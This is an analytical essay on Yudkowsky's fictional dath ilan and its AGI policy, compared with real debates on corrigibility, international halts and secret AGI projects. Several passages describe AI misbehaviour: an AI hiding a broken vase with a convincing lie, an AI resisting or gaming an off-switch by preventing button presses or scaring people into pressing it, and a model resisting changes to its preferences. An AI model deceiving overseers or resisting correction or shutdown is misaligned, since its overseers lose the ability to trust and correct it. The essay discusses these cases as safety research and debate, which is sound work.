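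Christiano's own idea starts with a house-cleaning AI that breaks a valuable vase. It could tell the owner, quietly clear up the pieces, make a clumsy attempt to hide what happened, or buy an identical vase and lie convincingly. The owner rates each of the first three worse than the one before, but gives the last the top score because nothing seems to be wrong. Small deceptions therefore score worse than honesty, and only a thorough one scores better. Christiano thinks this low-scoring gap between honesty and successful deception makes corrigibility a distinct kind of behaviour, which a system might learn without anyone listing its parts. He doesn't claim to know how to keep a system on the corrigible side of the gap. The convincing lie still gets the best score, and another reader couldn't see how the gap would hold back a powerful optimizer.

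### The off-switch on Earth

Yudkowsky's own institute has tried and failed to design the off-switch that dath ilan finds trivial. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints parts of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the attempts. An AI is given two scores, U1 for how well it follows instructions and U2 for how cleanly it shuts down, and pressing a button should switch it from pursuing U1 to pursuing U2. But while the AI is pursuing U1, it expects to do worse on U1 if somebody presses the button, so it has a reason to prevent the press or delete the code behind the button.

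A natural repair is a combined score V, equal to U1 if nobody has pressed the button and U2 if somebody has. The AI now keeps the code, but it compares the two branches. If shutting down would score higher, it has a reason to frighten people into pressing the button, and if following instructions would score higher, it has a reason to stop them. The designers could rescale the scores so that the AI expects, say, 0.8 either way. But if something then goes wrong with its task and the expected U1 drops to 0.5, shutting down scores 0.3 higher than carrying on. A further proposal amounts to making the AI believe that nobody can ever press the button. The AI then has a reason to arrange for people to press the button whenever it has a setback, because it would conclude that the setback can't happen either. The institute held workshops on the problem, with an International Mathematical Olympiad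 gold medallist among the participants, and nobody found a good answer.

The supplement concludes that corrigibility is "anti-natural" and gets harder as systems get smarter, because an intelligent system solves problems by finding ways around obstacles, which can include its developers' safeguards. It cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, resisted having its preferences changed. Christiano's argument about the vase supports the opposite view. The failures with utility functions show that several simple definitions fail, but a trained system might still be corrigible without one.

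Max Harms, a researcher at the institute, wants to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he argues that any other goal, such as curing cancer, gives an AI reasons to resist correction. His approach is close to the Basement's sixteenth principle, which the Basement wouldn't try in a hurry. Harms also calls the approach extremely dangerous and would rather slow AI development down, but he thinks it is worth trying if the race continues. He knew of almost no experiments on it, and effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time. Dath ilan, by contrast, assigns a fifth of its best people to the whole problem of building a safe AGI.

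### What the 97 percent covers

Keltham is astonished that the market price on the frozen dead being revived is 97 percent. At that price, the Keepers apparently think they could make thirty unrelated predictions of this kind and be wrong only once. Ordinary traders could hardly be so sure about the distant future, but Keepers may trade in this market, and Keltham thinks the price reflects an ability that only they know they have.

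He adds that the price is the chance that the frozen will actually come back. For that to happen, Civilization has to last long enough, the bodies have to stay safe and the technology has to work. If these three steps were independent and equally risky, each would need a probability of about 99 percent, since 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 is about 0.97. The price therefore implies a very low chance that an AGI destroys everyone first.

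Some readers found this absurdly confident. They argued that a thousand separate threats with a 0.003 percent chance each would add up to the whole 3 percent, and that riots or sabotage could destroy the bodies even if Civilization survived. Another reader replied with estimates from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. Over a thousand years, those estimates give a risk of one in 100,000 from asteroids and comets and one in 1,000 from supervolcanoes. That would leave most of the 3 percent for dangers that people create.

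Dath ilan could have a low risk of destruction without having a high chance of building an aligned AGI. Readers who thought it might revive its dead without one pointed out that its chance of solving alignment could then be below 1 percent, and Kwa dropped "97% chance to solve alignment" from the title of his compilation. Other readers thought restoring a frozen brain was so hard that nobody could be 97 percent sure of it without counting on a powerful AI.

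Kwa's compilation still includes a note that Yudkowsky confirmed the reading in which dath ilan solves alignment, though in the discussion Kwa said only that Yudkowsky "seems to agree". The passage about the Basement also supports this reading but doesn't prove it. Civilization is delaying its AGI but fully intends to build one, so if it revived the dead without ever building an AGI, either its central plan would have failed or it would have changed its mind.

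## What the picture argues about Earth, and the objections

Yudkowsky wrote dath ilan's AGI policy as part of a fictional world, but it contains an argument about the real one. It goes roughly like this:

1. An AGI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so its makers would get no second try.
2. Learning how to give one the right goals may take generations.
3. The ideas and computers needed to build AGI spread, so a careful group can't stay ahead of careless ones for long.
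4. A competent civilization would therefore stop the race, close off the research and work out the theory before building anything.

Readers have made most of the connections between dath ilan's approach and Earth. One example is Kwa's compilation, *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*. Someone who discussed it took the lesson to be that people could probably solve alignment if they could coordinate without limit. Yudkowsky has made the connection himself at least once, to rule it out. In a September 2021 chat with anonymous invitees, transcribed in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, one participant suggested that the real difficulty was coordination. Yudkowsky replied that he had written about a world coordinated enough to halt its computing industry and make powerful computers only in one hidden base, but "Earth was never going to go down that route".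 He thought Earth had a technical problem at any remotely plausible level of cooperation.

### The premises outside the fiction

*AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), last updated in May 2025, contains his main argument that there is no second try. He grants that developers can learn a lot from AIs too weak to kill them. But he argues that at some point they will run one that can, and if its goals are wrong, nobody will be left to fix them. He says he isn't asking for perfection, and would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks anyone who got that far could get the risk under 5 percent with only slightly more effort.

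Yudkowsky doesn't think alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work. His example of such an idea comes from neural networks, in which each unit applies a simple function to its input and passes on the result. Most networks once used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, so the corrections made in training faded as they passed back through many layers. Its replacement, ReLU, is just max(x, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU works much better, but researchers took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects the builders of the first dangerous AGI to be working with the equivalent of sigmoids.

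In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a 2023 essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky says that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long as the more than 60 years between the first notion of AI and the systems of that year. That minimum is about one generation, whereas dath ilan has already spent several generations and plans to raise another.

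*AGI Ruin* also separates the shortage of time from the shortage of tries. Yudkowsky thinks either one alone would make alignment a terrible threat by historical standards. Dath ilan's researchers can wait as long as they like, but they still have to get the first dangerous system right. So by the standard of his non-fiction, dath ilan is still in serious danger, and its confidence about reviving the dead depends a good deal on the cleverness of its people.

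The time limit exists because hardware and ideas spread. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful groups hold back together, they only postpone this, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops completely everywhere. Dath ilan's policy is almost exactly such a stop.

In the 2021 chat he explains how researchers use up the remaining time. They gain more status the more they share, from a quiet internal result to a demonstration, a paper, the code and finally the trained model, and each step helps competitors more. If a company waits to close its research until its system is obviously close to AGI, almost everything a rival needs will already be public. Keeping ideas inside the company isn't enough if 150 employees know them, because some will talk to outsiders over a beer. He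 imagines the Chinese, Russian and French intelligence services all stealing the code. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France gives it to three French companies and everybody dies.

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), written in 2017, describes six things a responsible project would need: trustworthy leadership, closed research, security against theft, commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of alignment, and enough resources to stay ahead. An adequately resourced project, for example, would be two years ahead of anyone else. Yudkowsky also describes a level above "adequate" and "excellent", which he calls "unrealistic": a single worldwide project with no competitors, vastly more computing power and researchers than anyone else, and ten or more extra years to spend on alignment. He says this is how "our distant, surviving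 cousins" are doing it, in branches of history that split from ours centuries ago. He doesn't mention dath ilan, but the description fits the Basement of the World very well.

Yudkowsky then tells his readers not to try it. On Earth, he argues, the wrong people would probably end up in charge, so the attempt would just create a more dangerous competitor. If those people did manage to align an AGI, their control over it could make the future worse than extinction.

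None of these premises shows that a civilization should hide its reasons for stopping. Secrecy is justified only if the government can also stop everybody without explaining why, and if most of the people it stops don't already want to build an AGI.

### An open halt

In 2026, Earth was nowhere near halting AI development. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay from that spring, Yudkowsky notes that the chipmaker Nvidia was the world's most valuable company, at $4.5 trillion, because demand for its AI chips exceeded supply. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed. Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, could already find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser.

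Some politicians had asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centres until there were sensible regulations. He replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. The politicians later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

Yudkowsky himself proposes a public treaty that would gather the expensive chips used to train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres, which could operate only under international supervision. He argues that a partial ban would be nearly useless. In his view, shutting down 5 percent of AI research wouldn't save 5 percent of people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, somebody could still build the fatal system there.

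This essay also gives his clearest reason for openness. He wants the force behind the treaty to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and people can't avoid breaking a rule they have never heard of. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre from stolen chips, he argues, the other powers should already have said plainly that they would destroy it with conventional weapons, out of fear for their lives. He points to wars that began when someone misjudged a warning. On one historical view, Hitler read Britain's polite diplomatic language about Poland as a sign that Britain would give way. Dath ilan can do without such warnings because it has a single government and no foreign powers.

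He was less hopeful about the public in 2021. When an invitee to the chat asked about spreading fear of AI research, he said it might gain three months or perhaps two years but would lose a great deal of goodwill. He also thought officials might take the fear as a reason to build their own AGI first. He was more encouraged in the 2023 *Time* essay. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might cause extinction, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build it. He wrote that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would go on without them. He wanted the rest of humanity to step in and solve that problem.

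MIRI had meanwhile become more open about its own views. For more than four years it had kept *Six Dimensions* private, including its strict advice about closed research. When MIRI published the document, its employee Rob Bensinger explained that the institute had come to think humanity's chances were better if people talked more candidly. Yudkowsky has also written that he tried for some time not to panic people, and that this hadn't particularly worked.

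He and Soares even reject an open version of the Basement. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book, considers a worldwide ban that exempts one international laboratory. They reply that alchemists who work together still can't turn lead into gold. They also doubt that officials could refuse thousands of attractive research proposals for what might be decades. The operators at Chernobyl had failed three times to complete a test before the attempt that led to the 1986 disaster. NASA postponed the *Challenger* launch three times in quick succession before the shuttle's fatal flight. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that after three failed safety tests, an AI laboratory would also go ahead on the fourth attempt, because another delay would be embarrassing.

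Their plan for using the time is closer to dath ilan's. They still want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, but they recommend first investing in ways to make adults more intelligent. Dath ilan follows the same order, except that it gets its cleverer researchers by breeding them.

Their colleagues have drafted the legal part. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose to stop dangerous research through legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's summary, the main measures are limits on the scale of AI training and restrictions on certain research. The treaty would therefore still close off some knowledge, though everyone would know it did. Scher and colleagues believe it would work if governments adopted it today,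 but they admit that the political will doesn't exist and that progress in AI could make it less effective.

An open ban still requires a lot of monitoring. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's critical review of the book, objects to proposals that governments monitor powerful computers, make AI research a crime and forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best AI chips without oversight. These measures are milder than the surveillance in dath ilan, but of the same kind. Yudkowsky answers that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could prevent every country from getting nuclear weapons, yet governments greatly slowed their spread without one.

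### Arguing from an invented world

Yudkowsky has warned against generalizing from fictional evidence, or treating events in a story as if somebody had observed them. One reader raised this against Kwa's compilation, along with the related danger of anchoring, where a vivid example pulls a person's estimates towards it even though it proves nothing. Another pointed out that "here is an idea from fiction" and "here is an idea from fiction that worked there" contain almost the same information. It seems right that dath ilan's success adds nothing to the case for its policy, so the premises need support from Yudkowsky's arguments elsewhere. He avoids the mistake at least in the 2021 chat, where he brings up the fiction only as an example of what Earth won't do.

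A reviewer of *Project Lawful* made a related criticism, that Yudkowsky's worldview tends to prove right in the worlds he writes. For instance, the story's gods are set up so that decision theory and corrigibility matter enormously. The reviewer added that this is hard for any author to avoid, and agreed with a commenter that fiction is a good way to convey how someone thinks. For the AGI policy, the criticism matters most where Yudkowsky had to choose the answer to a doubtful question. He decided that the Keepers are honest and that nobody outside the Basement builds an AGI first. A real government would have to ensure both, and the story offers little guidance on how to do that.

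Yudkowsky also gives dath ilan an advantage in its population, whose median member is as intelligent as he is. One reader, who had liked dath ilan as a picture of how Earth might be if a few things had gone differently, was sad to learn this. Someone joked in reply that in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, the plan for a perfect revolution begins with living on the moon and discovering a sentient computer. The first reader later softened a little, because Earth could have tried heritage optimization too. But Earth would have had to start centuries ago. Enhancing adults would be faster, though people of ordinary intelligence would still have to agree to the halt that makes time for it.

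Another reader asked why a world of Yudkowskys should be expected to solve alignment, when the real Yudkowsky has failed to solve it and has helped to draw attention to AGI. The usual reply is that the cleverest people in such a world would be far more intelligent than he is. A further reader didn't think intelligence was the problem, arguing that building AI recklessly is more profitable than building it carefully, and that clever people respond to profit too. Similarly, somebody argued that smarter drug regulators would catch more errors, but patients would be no better off because smarter drug companies would hide their errors better.

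Suppose two companies each get 3 if both stop and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the other does, a company gains 1 by racing, so two very clever companies could both race and get 1 each. Under functional decision theory, which every dath ilani learns, both stop if each knows that the other reasons in the same way. They will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. Intelligence alone isn't enough for this, because each company also needs good reason to trust how the other thinks.

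The example leaves out the danger, though. Nobody would want to race alone if they believed it would kill them too, so Earth's race depends on disbelief in the danger as well as on profit. Yudkowsky said much the same in 2021, when he described developers who would happily build an unaligned AGI because they expected it to be exciting or lucrative and didn't expect it to destroy the world.

Yudkowsky largely agrees with his critics about incentives. In the chat he calls it futile to wish that everybody would act against their incentives, and suggests that DeepMind should let researchers earn promotions for discoveries they don't publish. In *Only Law* he says that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to shut the lab down, Google would replace him. A binding treaty is meant for people who respond to incentives like these, so the objection weakens dath ilan as a model more than it weakens his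 proposal.

### Secrecy without dath ilan

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a secret project on Earth would make things worse. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he estimates that AI companies typically announce a major new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects them to hide an AGI for longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. Meanwhile, they would use it to build still more powerful systems.

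A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was safe. Company leaders and some officials would make the final decisions, and they would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that this small group believes is aligned. If the group did get alignment right, its members would have unprecedented power over everyone else, and he expects even well-meaning people to be tempted to abuse that power.

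He used to favour secrecy himself, because he thought that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government would find out whatever the American public knew. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Many of these problems depend on conditions that are different in dath ilan.

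| | Dath ilan | An AI company on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | None, under a single world government | Several, already racing |
| What the secret protects | A halt | A system under construction |
| Who checks the work | About a fifth of the world's cleverest people, for generations | A few dozen people, for months |
| What the leaders could gain personally | Little that the texts mention | Profit, and perhaps control of the world |

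The most important difference is that secrecy about AGI keeps people from building it in dath ilan, while a company's secrecy keeps people from stopping it.

Kokotajlo wants companies to keep their trained models away from terrorists, but to report what their best internal systems can do and publish their reasons for thinking them safe. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking for misalignment. Yudkowsky's call for closed research is mainly about the ideas and code that a rival could use to build an AGI, so he and Kokotajlo could agree on a fair amount. They would probably disagree about the outside researchers, since studying a system closely is also a good way to learn how to build one.

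Openness might not prevent a concentration of power. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay replied that whoever chooses the goals of a superintelligence will have all the power, whether that is the company or a president who takes over the project. The commenter argued that telling the public wouldn't give humanity a real say, because nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of billions of people.
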